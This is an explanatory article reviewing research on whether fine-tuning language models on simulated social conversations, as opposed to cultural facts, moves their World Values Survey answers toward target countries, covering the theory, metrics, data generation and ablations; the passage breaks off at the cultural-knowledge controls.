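# Whether cultural facts or social interaction shape the values of language models

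## The question, and the theory of human learning behind it

Cultural value adaptation is the practice of changing a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that it answers questions about what is good, important or acceptable much as people in a chosen country would. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025), a survey of research on culture and language technology, reports that models' answers tend to be closer to the values of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies than to those of other people. One way to correct this bias is to instruct the model, for example, to answer as a person living in Japan, but that works only if the model learned enough about Japanese values in its original training. The other way is to train the model further, which requires choosing the text to train it on.

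*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) trains the same model on two kinds of conversation to compare how they change its answers to questions about values. In one kind, two characters share facts about subjects such as Kung Pao chicken or the Heinerfest, a festival in the German city of Darmstadt. In the other, the characters have goals. For example, a mentor and a mentee discuss a research project, and one of them has a hidden goal of making the project serve the university's priorities. In this experiment, only the conversations between characters with goals clearly moved the model's answers towards those of the target countries. Liu and colleagues expected this result because of a theory of how children learn.

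### The terms

Declarative cultural knowledge means facts about a culture that someone can state explicitly, such as facts about its dishes, festivals, dances and customs. A norm statement is a sentence about how people in a culture expect one another to behave, for instance that a junior person in China should speak humbly to a senior one. Norm statements are hard to classify in any contrast between facts and social life, because they are phrased as facts but are about conduct.

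Social-interaction data consists of written conversations between characters who each have their own goals. In the main experiment, language models play both characters, so no humans take part in the conversations.

These experiments measure only expressed values, which are the answers a model gives to questions about what is good, important or acceptable. Liu and colleagues compare the model's answers with people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of public attitudes. They call even the human answers a proxy, since what people tell a survey may differ from what they value.

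Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It can change all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, but researchers often use a method that needs less computing, the LoRA adapter. They leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones. For a table of weights W, the adapter adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, multiplied by a constant. The number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A, is called the rank, and Liu and colleagues set it at 4. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that means training 32,768 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Since the original weights stay fixed, two adapters trained on different texts start from exactly the same model, which makes it easier to trace a difference in their answers back to the texts.

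An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. The altered version is a control arm, and it should otherwise match the main version. The Kung Pao chicken conversations are a control arm because they still have two characters talking but leave out the social dealings.

### Cultural learning

The theory comes from developmental psychology. In *Cultural Learning*, Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner (1993) asked why human tools and customs accumulate improvements over generations while the habits of other animals do not. They argued that humans copy one another unusually accurately because they can understand how other people see a situation.

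Much social learning doesn't require this understanding. A young chimpanzee notices the stone and the open nut that its mother has left behind, and works out for itself how to crack nuts. The mother has drawn its attention to the right spot, but it doesn't learn her method. Cultural learning begins when the learner tries to take the other's point of view. The authors call this learning "not from another, but through another". They describe three forms, which appear in children in a fixed order.

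Imitative learning emerges at around nine months, when a child begins to reproduce both what an adult does and the purpose of doing it. If an infant watches someone open a jar and then opens it in its own way, it has learned about jars but has not imitated the adult. An infant who copies the twisting motion without applying any pressure, unaware that the aim is to open the jar, is only mimicking. To imitate, the child has to understand the adult's intention, because that determines which parts of the action matter. For example, a child who sees an adult throw a toy aeroplane overhand has to know what the adult is trying to do to judge whether an underhand throw would work too.

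Instructed learning follows at about four. The child takes in an adult's instructions and later uses them to direct its own behaviour, as when a child doing a puzzle tells itself to look for the corner piece. This requires the child to see that the adult understands the task differently, and to relate the two understandings. On this account, the child retains a dialogue between two points of view. The same ability lets a child of this age predict that another person will act on a belief the child knows to be false. Merely repeating an adult's words does not count as instructed learning. A two-year-old who reaches for an electrical outlet, stops and says "No!" has probably stopped because of an earlier punishment, and the word just accompanies the stopping.

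Children begin to learn collaboratively at six or seven, when they can think about what someone else thinks of their own thoughts. For example, two children watch someone pour water from one beaker into another. One says the water is now higher and the other says it is thinner, and between them they may work out that the amount is unchanged, which neither understood before. Because no one passes on existing knowledge in this kind of learning, Liu and colleagues set it aside. They wanted models to adapt to cultures that already exist.

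They turned the other two forms into training tasks. To represent imitation, the model practices producing each character's turns. To represent instruction and the reading of intentions, it writes a short note, called an intent annotation, on what a speaker meant by a turn.

The translation is loose in places. Liu and colleagues describe imitation as copying behaviour "without necessarily understanding the underlying intent", which Tomasello and colleagues would class as mimicry. The model experiment also leaves out collaborative learning, the part of the theory closest to values, and this may matter more than it first appears. Tomasello and colleagues' 1993 theory is mainly about tools, words and skills, and they discuss morals mostly under collaboration. They cite evidence that peer discussion in which children critique each other's reasoning is essential to moral reasoning at school age,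 and they take seriously Piaget's suggestion that children construct Western moral concepts among themselves.

### Why facts alone might not pass on values

The case against facts rests on the view of Tomasello and colleagues that a cultural learner retains more than knowledge of an activity. The learner also retains part of the exchange, including the other person's perspective, and this continues to guide them afterwards. A list of the ingredients of Kung Pao chicken contains very little of that perspective, while a conversation between a junior and a senior researcher contains a good deal, because the reader can observe who gives way and how a polite refusal sounds.

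The usual definition of values supports the same conclusion. In their taxonomy, Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen define values as beliefs about desirable ends or behaviours, ranked by importance, and classify cuisines and holidays separately as "concepts". People reveal this ranking mainly when two goods conflict, for example when a mentee must choose between candour and deference. Such conflicts are common for characters with private goals but rare in descriptions of festivals.

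This is an inference from the theory, and nobody in 1993 tested it. Even for children, the claim that learners retain the other's perspective is partly true by definition, because Tomasello and colleagues do not call learning cultural unless it leaves that trace. They also offered a hypothesis about when infants absorb an adult's behaviour in this way, but said they had no evidence for it yet.

### Why statements might be enough

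People also pass on culture by stating it. *Cultural Learning Redux* (Tomasello, 2016), Tomasello's own revision of the theory, gives much more weight to general statements, such as an adult's remark that chestnuts grow on a certain kind of tree. Children hear such a remark as something "we" know, backed by the group's authority, rather than as the speaker's opinion, and they apply it to new cases. The main amendment concerns conformity. Children feel pressure to do things as their group does them, and they press others to comply, often in general terms like "You can't do it like that!"

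A sentence about chestnuts is simple declarative knowledge, but the child hears it during an interaction. The child can tell from eye contact, or from hearing its own name, that someone means to teach it something, and this leads it to trust what it hears. A fact in a training file comes without these cues. The chestnut example is therefore evidence against the strong view that statements cannot convey culture, but it does not show that they can do so without interaction.

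Research on how people move from "is" to "ought" is harder for the sceptic about facts to explain. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, reviews evidence that people confuse what is common with what is right. In one experiment, children heard that a certain kind of music was common in a group. They then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, with explanations such as "that's not allowed", though no one had told them of any rule. The University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* reports that the groups were invented ones called Hibbles and Glerks, and that the tendency appeared from age 4 to 13 but weakened as children got older. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* reports the same tendency in mainland China, though in a somewhat different form.

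Tworek and Cimpian examined the same step from fact to value judgement in five studies with 629 children and adults, using a holiday custom. People explain the custom of giving roses on Valentine's Day by a quality of the roses, such as their beauty, and conclude from this that giving roses is good. The control arm also contained facts about holidays.

The evidence on adults is mixed. In the Hibbles and Glerks study, adults did not judge as the children did, but Heyes cites other work in which adults did blend what is common with what is right. In one case, adults from 30 European countries rated questionable behaviours as more justifiable the more common they thought those behaviours were. These judgements also differ from the ones a survey collects. The children disapproved of people breaking the custom they had heard about. It would take a further step for facts about music or roses to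 change someone's opinion on an unrelated matter, such as obedience to parents. A language model trained on human writing might have picked up the tendency to move from "is" to "ought", but child psychology cannot settle whether it would also take that further step.

The model experiment doesn't compare pure interaction with pure statement either, because its social training includes some intent annotations that state what a culture requires. One explains that a speaker stays humble and respectful because Chinese culture expects this towards someone of higher status or age. Liu and colleagues themselves treat such notes as instruction.

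### Three claims

Discussions of this result easily run together three claims that need different evidence.

- Change: training on cultural facts alters a model's answers to value questions.
- Direction: the alteration brings the answers closer to those of people in the target culture.
- Necessity: answers move towards the target culture only if the training includes social interaction.

Change is the easiest to show. A researcher asks a model the same questions before and after training and compares the answers. Some difference is likely because, as Liu and colleagues remark, any update to a model's weights affects its predictions.

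Measuring the direction in which a model's values shift requires human answers to compare with, preferably from more than one country. Suppose a model learns facts about Germany and its answers move closer to those in a German survey. If they move just as far towards the answers in a Japanese survey, the training may only have made the model less extreme, and the German content may have had no effect.

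Necessity is much harder to establish, because the claim covers every kind of training anyone might try. A single dataset with no social interaction in it would refute the claim if it moved a model's answers towards a culture. But if one set of facts about food and festivals fails to do so, all other non-social text, including norm statements, remains untested. An ablation shows only what social data contributed within one method, compared with one control. In their introduction, Liu and colleagues call social-interaction data and intent understanding "essential" for adapting models through cultural learning, but in their conclusion they claim early evidence that such data "can help".

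## Choosing a measure of the model's values

To test any of these claims, a researcher has to turn a model's expressed values into numbers. Liu and colleagues tell the model to answer as a specific respondent to the World Values Survey, repeat this for many respondents in each country, and measure how closely the model's answers match the real ones. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) had earlier used this approach to compare models with survey respondents in Egypt and the United States, and Liu and colleagues adopted it from there.

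### The survey questions

The human answers come from the survey's seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered 94,728 people in 64 countries or territories. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) converted this wave into a test for language models. Liu and colleagues use its version of the questions for the United Kingdom, China, Germany, Mexico and Japan.

The researchers use only one of the survey's 13 categories, the one on social values, norms and stereotypes. They chose it because it is closest to the social and cultural norms on which they based their training conversations. Most of the survey's questions on religion, ethics and trust fall into other categories, so these questions don't affect the score.

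The World Values Survey has 45 items in this category, and the model answers 44 of them. Zhao and colleagues kept only questions whose answers have a natural order, which probably excluded an item on whether society needs revolution, reform or defence. In the remaining items, people rate the importance of family, friends, leisure, politics, work and religion. They choose qualities that children should learn at home, such as obedience or imagination, and name groups they would not like as neighbours. They agree or disagree with statements such as "Work is a duty towards society".

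Zhao and colleagues merged each item with its instructions and answer scale to form a question that makes sense on its own. One asks how important leisure time is in your life, on a scale from 1 for "very important" to 4 for "not at all important". The conversion makes people's and the model's answers to some items less comparable. An interviewer shows people the whole list of eleven qualities for children and lets them choose up to five, but the model judges each quality separately and could choose all eleven.

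### Persona prompts

A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person. For each country, Liu and colleagues draw 1,000 survey respondents at random and write a prompt from each one's details. The prompt tells the model that it currently lives in the country, and then lists:

- the type of settlement and the region
- gender, age and marital status
- whether the person was born in the country
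- the number of people in the household
- education, profession, employment and social class

One persona might be a married 52-year-old shop worker from a small town in Mexico who was born in that country and describes herself as working class. The model receives this description, then a single survey question and a request to reply with only the number of an answer. Each model answers 44 questions for 1,000 personas in each of five countries, which gives 220,000 answers per model.

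Each persona therefore answers each question only once. By contrast, AlKhamissi and colleagues wrote every question in four wordings, sampled five answers to each wording and kept the most common one, so that a single odd answer mattered less.

A prompt can also name only the country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) recommends this method, called cultural prompting, as a way for users to partly reduce a model's cultural bias. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a study of attitudes to mental health, gives an example that begins "you are an average human being born in China and living in China".

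A country-only prompt gives the model the same instruction every time, so its answers to a question can differ only because of randomness in text generation. With persona prompts, the answers can also vary with the person described, such as a student or a pensioner, and researchers can compare each answer with that of a particular person. Liu and colleagues tried both kinds of prompt on seven models before training them, and persona prompts matched the survey more closely for six. But the difference was sometimes tiny, including for Llama 3.1 8B, the model they use in most of their comparisons.

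Not every model makes good use of such details. When Zhao and colleagues added a respondent's country, type of settlement and education to the prompt, the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral moved closer to people's, while those of two smaller models, Alpaca and Vicuna, moved further away. All four models are old, but Alpaca and Vicuna are about as large as the biggest models in the main study.

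Even a model that imitated people perfectly could not get every answer right from a persona prompt, because two people with the same age, job and class can still disagree about obedience or religion. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, call such traits "only indirect proxies" for the values behind people's answers, and build their personas from answers to value questions instead.

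### Comparing a whole country's answers

Liu and colleagues' main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers lies from the survey's. For question i, let Pᵢ(k) be the share of the model's answers that went to option k, and Qᵢ(k) the share of real respondents who chose that option. The score for a country is

KL = (1/M) × Σᵢ Σₖ Pᵢ(k) × log( Pᵢ(k) / Qᵢ(k) )

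where M is the number of questions, here 44. The inner sum covers the options of one question, and the outer sum covers the questions. An option adds to the total if the model chooses it too often and subtracts from it if the model chooses it too rarely. The total for a question can't fall below zero, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose that people and the model answer the question about leisure time with the following invented shares. The last column uses natural logarithms.

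| Answer | Survey share (Q) | Model share (P) | P × log(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.2355 |
| Rather important | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.0811 |
| Not very important | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.0503 |
| Not at all important | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.0183 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0858 |

The divergence is about 0.086. If the model had answered "very important" for every persona, the divergence would have been log(1/0.50), or 0.69. Before training, the seven models' average scores range from 0.48 to 0.63, much closer to 0.69 than to 0.086. For example, a model would score 0.60 on a question if it gave every persona the same answer and 55% of people chose that answer.

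KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Swapping the model and the survey in this example would give 0.094 instead of 0.086. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is the same in either order. In this example it is 0.149. They found similar trends with both measures.

Both measures ignore the order of the answers. Zhao and colleagues point out that if every person answers 1 on a ten-point scale, a model that always answers 2 gets the same KL divergence as one that always answers 10. They prefer the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match people's answers.

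### Comparing individual answers

A model can match a country's survey totals while getting every person's answer wrong. For example, two pensioners might agree that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time, while two students disagree. If the model answers "disagree" for both pensioners and "agree" for both students, the survey and the model each have two people agreeing and two disagreeing. The KL divergence is therefore zero, although all four of the model's answers are wrong.

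To detect such swaps, Liu and colleagues also calculate individual-level accuracy:

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σₙ (1/M) × Σᵢ I(ŷₙᵢ, yₙᵢ)

Here N is the number of personas, ŷₙᵢ is the model's answer to question i as persona n, and yₙᵢ is the real respondent's answer. The function I equals 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the share of answers that the model gets exactly right, which is zero in the example of the pensioners and students.

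Accuracy also has a weakness, because a model can score higher by ignoring less common answers. In the leisure example, a model that answered "very important" for everyone would be right half the time, despite its poor KL divergence. A model that chose answers at random in the survey's proportions would have a KL divergence close to zero but be right only about 37% of the time.

The two scores sometimes disagree. Liu and colleagues tried AlKhamissi and colleagues' anthropological prompting, which guides the model to reason like an anthropologist before it answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, this improved the KL divergence from 0.601 to 0.569 but lowered accuracy from 31.6% to 30.4%. They used only 50 personas per country for this test, so the small drop in accuracy may be noise.

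These accuracy figures are low. Random guessing would be right about 36% of the time, because 20 of the 44 items have only two possible answers and the rest have three to five. Before training, six of the seven models score below that. One possible reason is that people could choose no more than five of the eleven children's qualities listed, so a model that approves of nearly all of them will often be wrong. A rise from 32% to 36% would only bring a model up to the level of guessing.

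The choice of scoring rule can change which model appears better. AlKhamissi and colleagues used both plain accuracy and a "soft" score that gives partial credit for near misses, so that "rather important" in place of "very important" earns two thirds of a point. AceGPT, a model with extra training in Arabic, matched Egyptian respondents better than GPT-3.5 did by plain accuracy (29.7% against 26.0%), but GPT-3.5 was slightly ahead on the soft score. Liu and colleagues give no partial credit.

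AlKhamissi and colleagues also paired Egyptian and American respondents whose demographic details matched except for region. They left out every question that both people in a pair answered alike, so a model earned no credit for answers that do not distinguish the two countries. Liu and colleagues count all 44 questions, including any that two countries answer alike, which makes their scores weaker evidence for the claim about direction.

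### Refused answers

Models sometimes decline to answer a sensitive question because of their safety training. When Liu and colleagues calculate KL divergence, they put these refusals into an extra category and treat them as wrong. This prevents a model from improving its score by answering only the easy questions. It also means the score improves if training merely makes the model refuse less often.

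With the extra category, a single refusal by the model would make the divergence infinite. The formula divides by the human share of that category, which would be zero because Zhao and colleagues treat survey answers of "don't know" and "no answer" as missing data. All the published scores are finite, so either no model ever refused or the calculation includes some adjustment, such as replacing the zero with a very small number. Liu and colleagues do not specify one.

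The size of that number could matter a good deal. If a model refused 2% of the time, the refusals would add about 0.06 to the divergence if the researchers replaced zero with 0.001, and about 0.20 if they used one in a million. For comparison, training on social conversations lowered the average divergence of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.09 when Liu and colleagues asked the questions in English. The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids this problem because it stays finite when one of the shares is zero.

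### Imitation and default answers

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) rejects survey comparisons altogether as a test of cultural alignment. Even if these comparisons are valid, Liu and colleagues' procedure measures something narrower than a model's values. They use the same persona prompts before and after training, and even their country-only prompt specifies a culture, so their scores show how well a model imitates respondents from a country when instructed to. After training, a model might answer better as a Mexican shop worker but still give its old answers to a user who asks for its opinion without mentioning Mexico.

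Other studies measure a model's answers with and without a persona separately. In a Leiden University thesis, Hillenaar asked GPT-4.1 World Values Survey questions both ways and found that personas only sometimes brought its answers closer to people's. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that, in tests of seven models, assigned personas faded over long conversations and the models returned to their default behaviour. To find out whether training has changed those defaults, a researcher would have to ask the same 44 questions with no persona or country in the prompt.

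## Building and training on social-interaction data

Researchers had trained language models on simulated social exchanges before, but with other aims. *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the main study's) used a ten-by-ten grid of language-model agents. One agent drafts an answer to a controversial question, its neighbours rate and comment on the draft, and the agent revises it. The team turned these exchanges into 169,000 training samples. They wanted answers that fit society's norms in general, so the samples do not represent any one country. In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024), a single model plays every role in a social scene to simulate the possible consequences of its answer.

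*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) did aim at particular cultures. The researchers had language models play an English character called Lily and characters from other cultures, such as an Arab man called Abdul. Lily discussed questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes with each of them. One question is whether making your parents proud is a main goal in your life. The researchers gave the models the attitude of Abdul's culture and told them to conform to it. GPT-4 then extracted opinions from the dialogues, for example that Arabs see their parents' happiness as their own success. The team trained eight culture-specific models on 41,000 such samples.

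CulturePark used dialogue to produce statements of opinion, then trained models on those statements. Li and colleagues also tried asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to list ten reasons for each survey answer instead of using dialogue. Models trained on these lists were worse at detecting content such as hate speech, but this result doesn't show how dialogue affects a model's values.

Liu and colleagues' method, Cultural Learning-based Culture Adaptation (CLCA), trains the model on conversations in which the characters do not discuss survey questions. The researchers chose not to compare CLCA with earlier training methods, partly because those methods train on the survey data used to test CLCA.

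### Writing the conversations

The format comes from *SOTOPIA* (2023), a test of social skill in which language models play characters with private goals. Liu and colleagues took scenarios from its successor, *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), and had GPT-4 rewrite them for each country. For example, Anthony became Henrik or Kenji, and a bar in London became a teahouse in Suzhou. They also prompted GPT-4 for goals and secrets that play a key role in "inciting or resolving conflicts".

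Further scenarios were generated from the norms in Social Chemistry, a dataset of everyday social rules, and in the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to cultures. Written norms therefore shape the material before any character speaks. There are 1,056 scenarios in total, about 200 for each country.

Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B, the teacher model, then play the characters. Both receive the setting and each character's name, age, gender and occupation, but each receives only its own character's goal and secret. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) illustrates such a set-up with the sale of an antique chair. The seller is asking $100, and only the buyer's model receives the buyer's goal, which is to pay $80.

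A single model, given both characters' goals, could write the whole conversation instead. Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. When one model wrote everything, the characters reached their goals more often, and human judges found the dialogue more natural. But in bargaining scenes these characters always struck a deal, while characters played by separate models tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely. Separate models suit a theory about reading intentions because each has to infer the other's goal from the conversation, but their dialogue is stiffer and wordier.

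SOTOPIA-π uses GPT-4's ratings of the characters' conduct as a training signal, and *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trains social skill by reinforcement learning in the same environment. Liu and colleagues instead use the conversations for the values that show in how people deal with each other, and ignore whether the characters succeed.

The teacher's instructions include two descriptions of a country's culture, meant to make the characters behave like people from that country. One puts Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture into words. China's description includes "highly hierarchical, moderately collective", and Germany's begins "moderately equal, highly individualistic". The other uses the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is based on answers to the World Values Survey and places countries on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. The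 teacher therefore has a summary of each country's values before it starts writing.

Liu and colleagues treat the teacher as a "hypothetical culture expert" and acknowledge that its conversations may contain stereotypes and caricatures. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to synthetic cultural data in general in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, because such data reflects a model's simulation rather than the judgement of people in the community. They collected values from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and found that models' simulations understated the variety of views and mostly resembled particular subgroups. The student model could therefore be learning Llama 70B's idea of Japan, which may be inaccurate.

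### Filtering and intent notes

GPT-4 checks each conversation in three steps. It first judges whether the conversation fits the culture. It then judges whether the conversation is well written, marking it down if sentences repeat towards the end or the content doesn't fit the setting. Finally, it reviews both judgements and gives an overall label. It also reports its confidence at each step. Liu and colleagues discard conversations that GPT-4 confidently labels bad, either for quality or overall.

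Llama generated data twice for every scenario, producing about 2,100 conversations, of which 509 were kept after GPT-4 judged them. The United Kingdom accounts for 143, China 107, Mexico 105, Germany 85 and Japan 69. About 37% of the British conversations were kept, but only 17% of the Japanese ones. Either Llama wrote worse Japanese scenes or GPT-4 judged them more harshly. The set contains roughly 250,000 words.

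A model then writes an intent annotation for each turn. The prompt describes the model as an expert in the culture and includes the setting and the characters' backgrounds, but not their private goals. The model must infer the speaker's intention, and may mention a social or cultural expectation only if it is very certain of one.

One published example takes place in a Chinese shopping mall. Li Wei, a 35-year-old security guard, asks Zhang Qi, a 45-year-old tourist, whether he is looking for something, a turn with the note "Offering help." Zhang asks the way to the restroom, with a note that he wants directions. Li Wei points him down the hallway, and Zhang thanks him and says he will take a look. Li Wei then offers to escort him, which the note explains as "showing respect and courtesy, as is customary in Chinese culture", especially towards an older person. Zhang thanks him again and goes,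 and the note reads "Politeness and appreciation."

The example is tamer than the method's description suggests, because the two men's goals don't conflict and a security guard in many countries might make the same offer. Its turns are also much shorter than the average of about 76 words. But it shows how the notes work. Most only name a purpose, while some add a norm statement. The share of notes that mention culture ranges from 30% for the United Kingdom to 53% for Mexico.

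Liu and colleagues had two people from each country check the notes on five of that country's conversations. The raters found 87% of all the notes plausible, and 79% of those that mentioned culture. Five conversations per country got 4 out of 5 for Germany, Britain and Mexico, and 5 out of 5 for China and Japan. But raters could disagree completely, with one calling a conversation an excellent example and another calling it impossible for the culture.

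### The two training tasks

The student model trains on two tasks. In the conversation task, which represents imitative learning, it receives one character's description and goal and produces that character's turns. Training raises the probability of the teacher's words. The student trains on every conversation twice, once from each side, so it learns both the guard's part and the tourist's.

The intent task represents instructed learning and the reading of intentions. The student reads the setting and the conversation, without being told to play a role, and writes the note. Only notes that mention a cultural expectation count as instruction.

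The student trains on finished transcripts, without talking to anyone. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, by contrast, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) later studied models that adapt through repeated interactions. Liu and colleagues describe one adapted version of each model and mention no separate adapters for the five countries, so the student probably trains on all 509 conversations together and relies on the persona prompt to identify the country.

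The researchers trained the Llama and Mistral models for three passes through the data and the Qwen models for one. They chose these settings after trying one and three passes and several learning rates, but they do not say which score they based the choice on. If it was the survey score, part of the improvement comes from picking the best of several attempts.

### Results for the seven models

The following scores are averages over the five countries, with the survey questions in English. Lower KL divergence is better.

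| Model | KL before | KL after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6011 | 0.5112 | 31.6% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.6319 | 0.6078 | 29.8% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.6081 | 0.5931 | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.4817 | 0.4880 | 44.1% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5956 | 0.5522 | 32.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5748 | 0.5317 | 32.7% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6081 | 0.6034 | 32.7% | 33.7% |

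Llama 3.1 8B improved by 0.090, more than twice as much as any other model. The two smaller Qwen models improved by 0.043 each, and the two smaller Llama models improved by less. Mistral 7B barely changed, and Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse. Liu and colleagues report one result per model, with no repeated training runs, so changes as small as these last two could be due to chance.

Most comparisons use Llama 3.1 8B, which makes differences easier to see, but this model's response to social conversations isn't typical. The median improvement across the seven models is 0.024.

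Qwen2.5 7B had less room to improve, because even before training it matched the survey better than any of the other six models did afterwards. Perhaps it had little to learn from the teacher's conversations. That would be easier to judge if the researchers had reported how closely the teacher, Llama 3.1 70B, matches the survey.

Liu and colleagues also translated the questions into Chinese, German, Spanish and Japanese and retested six of the models, leaving out Mistral. All six improved. Qwen2.5 7B improved by 0.015 and Llama 3.1 8B by 0.098, and Llama's accuracy rose by almost 12 percentage points. The training conversations were all in English, so the gain does not depend on this training being in the language of the test.

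The gains for Llama 3.1 8B differ widely between countries, which the average does not show. The table lists each country's gain, the number of training conversations, and the share of cultural notes that local raters accepted.

| Country | Conversations | Cultural notes accepted | KL before | KL after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 85 | 61% | 0.672 | 0.494 | 0.178 |
| Mexico | 105 | 71% | 0.539 | 0.463 | 0.076 |
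| United Kingdom | 143 | 89% | 0.627 | 0.551 | 0.076 |
| Japan | 69 | 92% | 0.572 | 0.502 | 0.070 |
| China | 107 | 75% | 0.596 | 0.546 | 0.050 |

Germany accounts for 40% of the total gain, and without it the average would fall from 0.090 to 0.068. Yet Germany had the second-smallest set of conversations, and its raters accepted the fewest cultural notes. If the student had improved by learning German norms from the conversations, German raters should have recognised those norms more readily, although this is weak evidence because the ratings cover only five conversations per country. The student's original answers were also furthest from the survey for Germany, so a general change in how it answers, such as a wider spread of answers, might have helped most there.

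The other models show no consistent pattern by country either. Llama 3.2 3B improved most for China, and Qwen2.5 0.5B improved most for Mexico. The United Kingdom had the most conversations, but three of the seven models moved further from British answers. Of the 35 combinations of model and country, 29 improved, some only in the third or fourth decimal place.

### Removing parts of the method

Liu and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on altered versions of the data to find out which parts of CLCA matter.

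| Training data | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6011 | 31.6% |
| Full CLCA | 0.5112 | 39.7% |
| Conversations only | 0.5704 | 34.5% |
| Intent notes only | 0.6037 | 31.2% |
| No filtering | 0.5639 | 36.1% |
| Conversations from Qwen2.5 32B | 0.5617 | 34.9% |

Training on both the conversations and the intent notes lowered the divergence by 0.090, far more than the sum of their separate effects. The conversations alone lowered it by 0.031, though even multi-turn conversations about arithmetic lowered it by 0.019. The intent notes alone had almost no effect.

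The four smaller Llama and Qwen models also did best with the two tasks combined. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, neither task helped by itself, but together they lowered the divergence by 0.043. The researchers conclude that imitation and instruction complement each other.

These results don't clearly favor either cultural facts or social interaction. Only the notes on the conversations state norms outright, and they had no effect alone, which counts against the idea that a model only needs to be told the norms. But conversations without notes also had little effect. Most of the 0.090 improvement in Llama 3.1 8B appeared only when the training set contained both conversations and notes, so the whole improvement can't be credited to interaction.

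Adding the notes to the conversations may help because the notes state what the culture expects, or because practice in naming any speaker's purpose helps the student use the conversations. A run with the cultural remarks deleted from the notes would help separate these explanations, but the researchers report none. The combined set also contains more training examples than either part, so unless the researchers adjusted for this, the student received more training as well. The unfiltered run shows, though, that adding data is not enough by itself.

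Without filtering, the student trained on roughly four times as many conversations but gained less than half as much, 0.037 instead of 0.090. Some of the discarded conversations were bad because they repeated sentences or included content unrelated to the setting. But GPT-4 also judged how well each conversation fitted the culture, and that judgement affected the overall label. Part of the benefit of filtering may therefore come from GPT-4's knowledge of the five cultures, as well as the teacher's.

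Using Qwen2.5 32B as the teacher lowered the divergence by 0.039, so the method doesn't depend on having Llama write the conversations, but the choice of teacher made a large difference. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a smaller dataset after filtering and to poorer writing, including conversations that mixed languages. Qwen2.5 32B is also less than half the size of Llama 3.1 70B and belongs to a different model family from the student. A comparison of only two teachers can't show how much each of these differences contributed.

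## Building the knowledge-only controls and comparing the results

Every ablation so far keeps the social conversations in some form. To test whether social interaction itself matters, Liu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on five datasets without any, three of arithmetic and two of cultural facts.

Fine-tuning a model on arithmetic provides a baseline, because almost any fine-tuning can change how a model answers value questions. *Value Drifts* (2025) trained the same base model on WildChat and on Alpaca, two datasets meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions, and the two versions expressed different values. If social conversations bring a model's answers closer to the survey, a researcher therefore needs to know how much closer unrelated text would bring them.

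### The arithmetic controls

The first control uses GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Liu and colleagues turned each problem into a single exchange in which a user asks the question and the model answers it. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the answer gives her May sales as 48/2 = 24. Any change in the survey score after this training should come from fine-tuning in general.

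The researchers replaced only the conversation and kept the social setting, the characters and their goals. In their illustration, Lisa Tiemann, a 65-year-old architect, and Jan Müller, a 15-year-old student, are in a café, each with a social goal, but the conversation is an arithmetic problem about Natalia's clips. The training text therefore still contains German names and a social scene. It also trains the model to answer a question after a description of a person, as the survey test requires. Either of these could raise the model's score slightly.

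The second control tests whether the model benefits from practice at longer conversations. It uses *MathChat* (2024), a benchmark of mathematical dialogues with several turns. One dialogue starts with Eliza's five hours of overtime, then asks about saving 20% of her weekly earnings.

The MathChat dialogues average 3.66 turns, while the social conversations average about 6.5. To test whether the number of turns matters, Liu and colleagues built the third control by joining randomly chosen MathChat dialogues in pairs, which raises the average to about 7.3 turns. However, each joined conversation changes subject halfway through.

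### The cultural-knowledge controls

Liu and colleagues knew of no existing dataset that presents cultural knowledge as conversation without social interaction, so they generated two.

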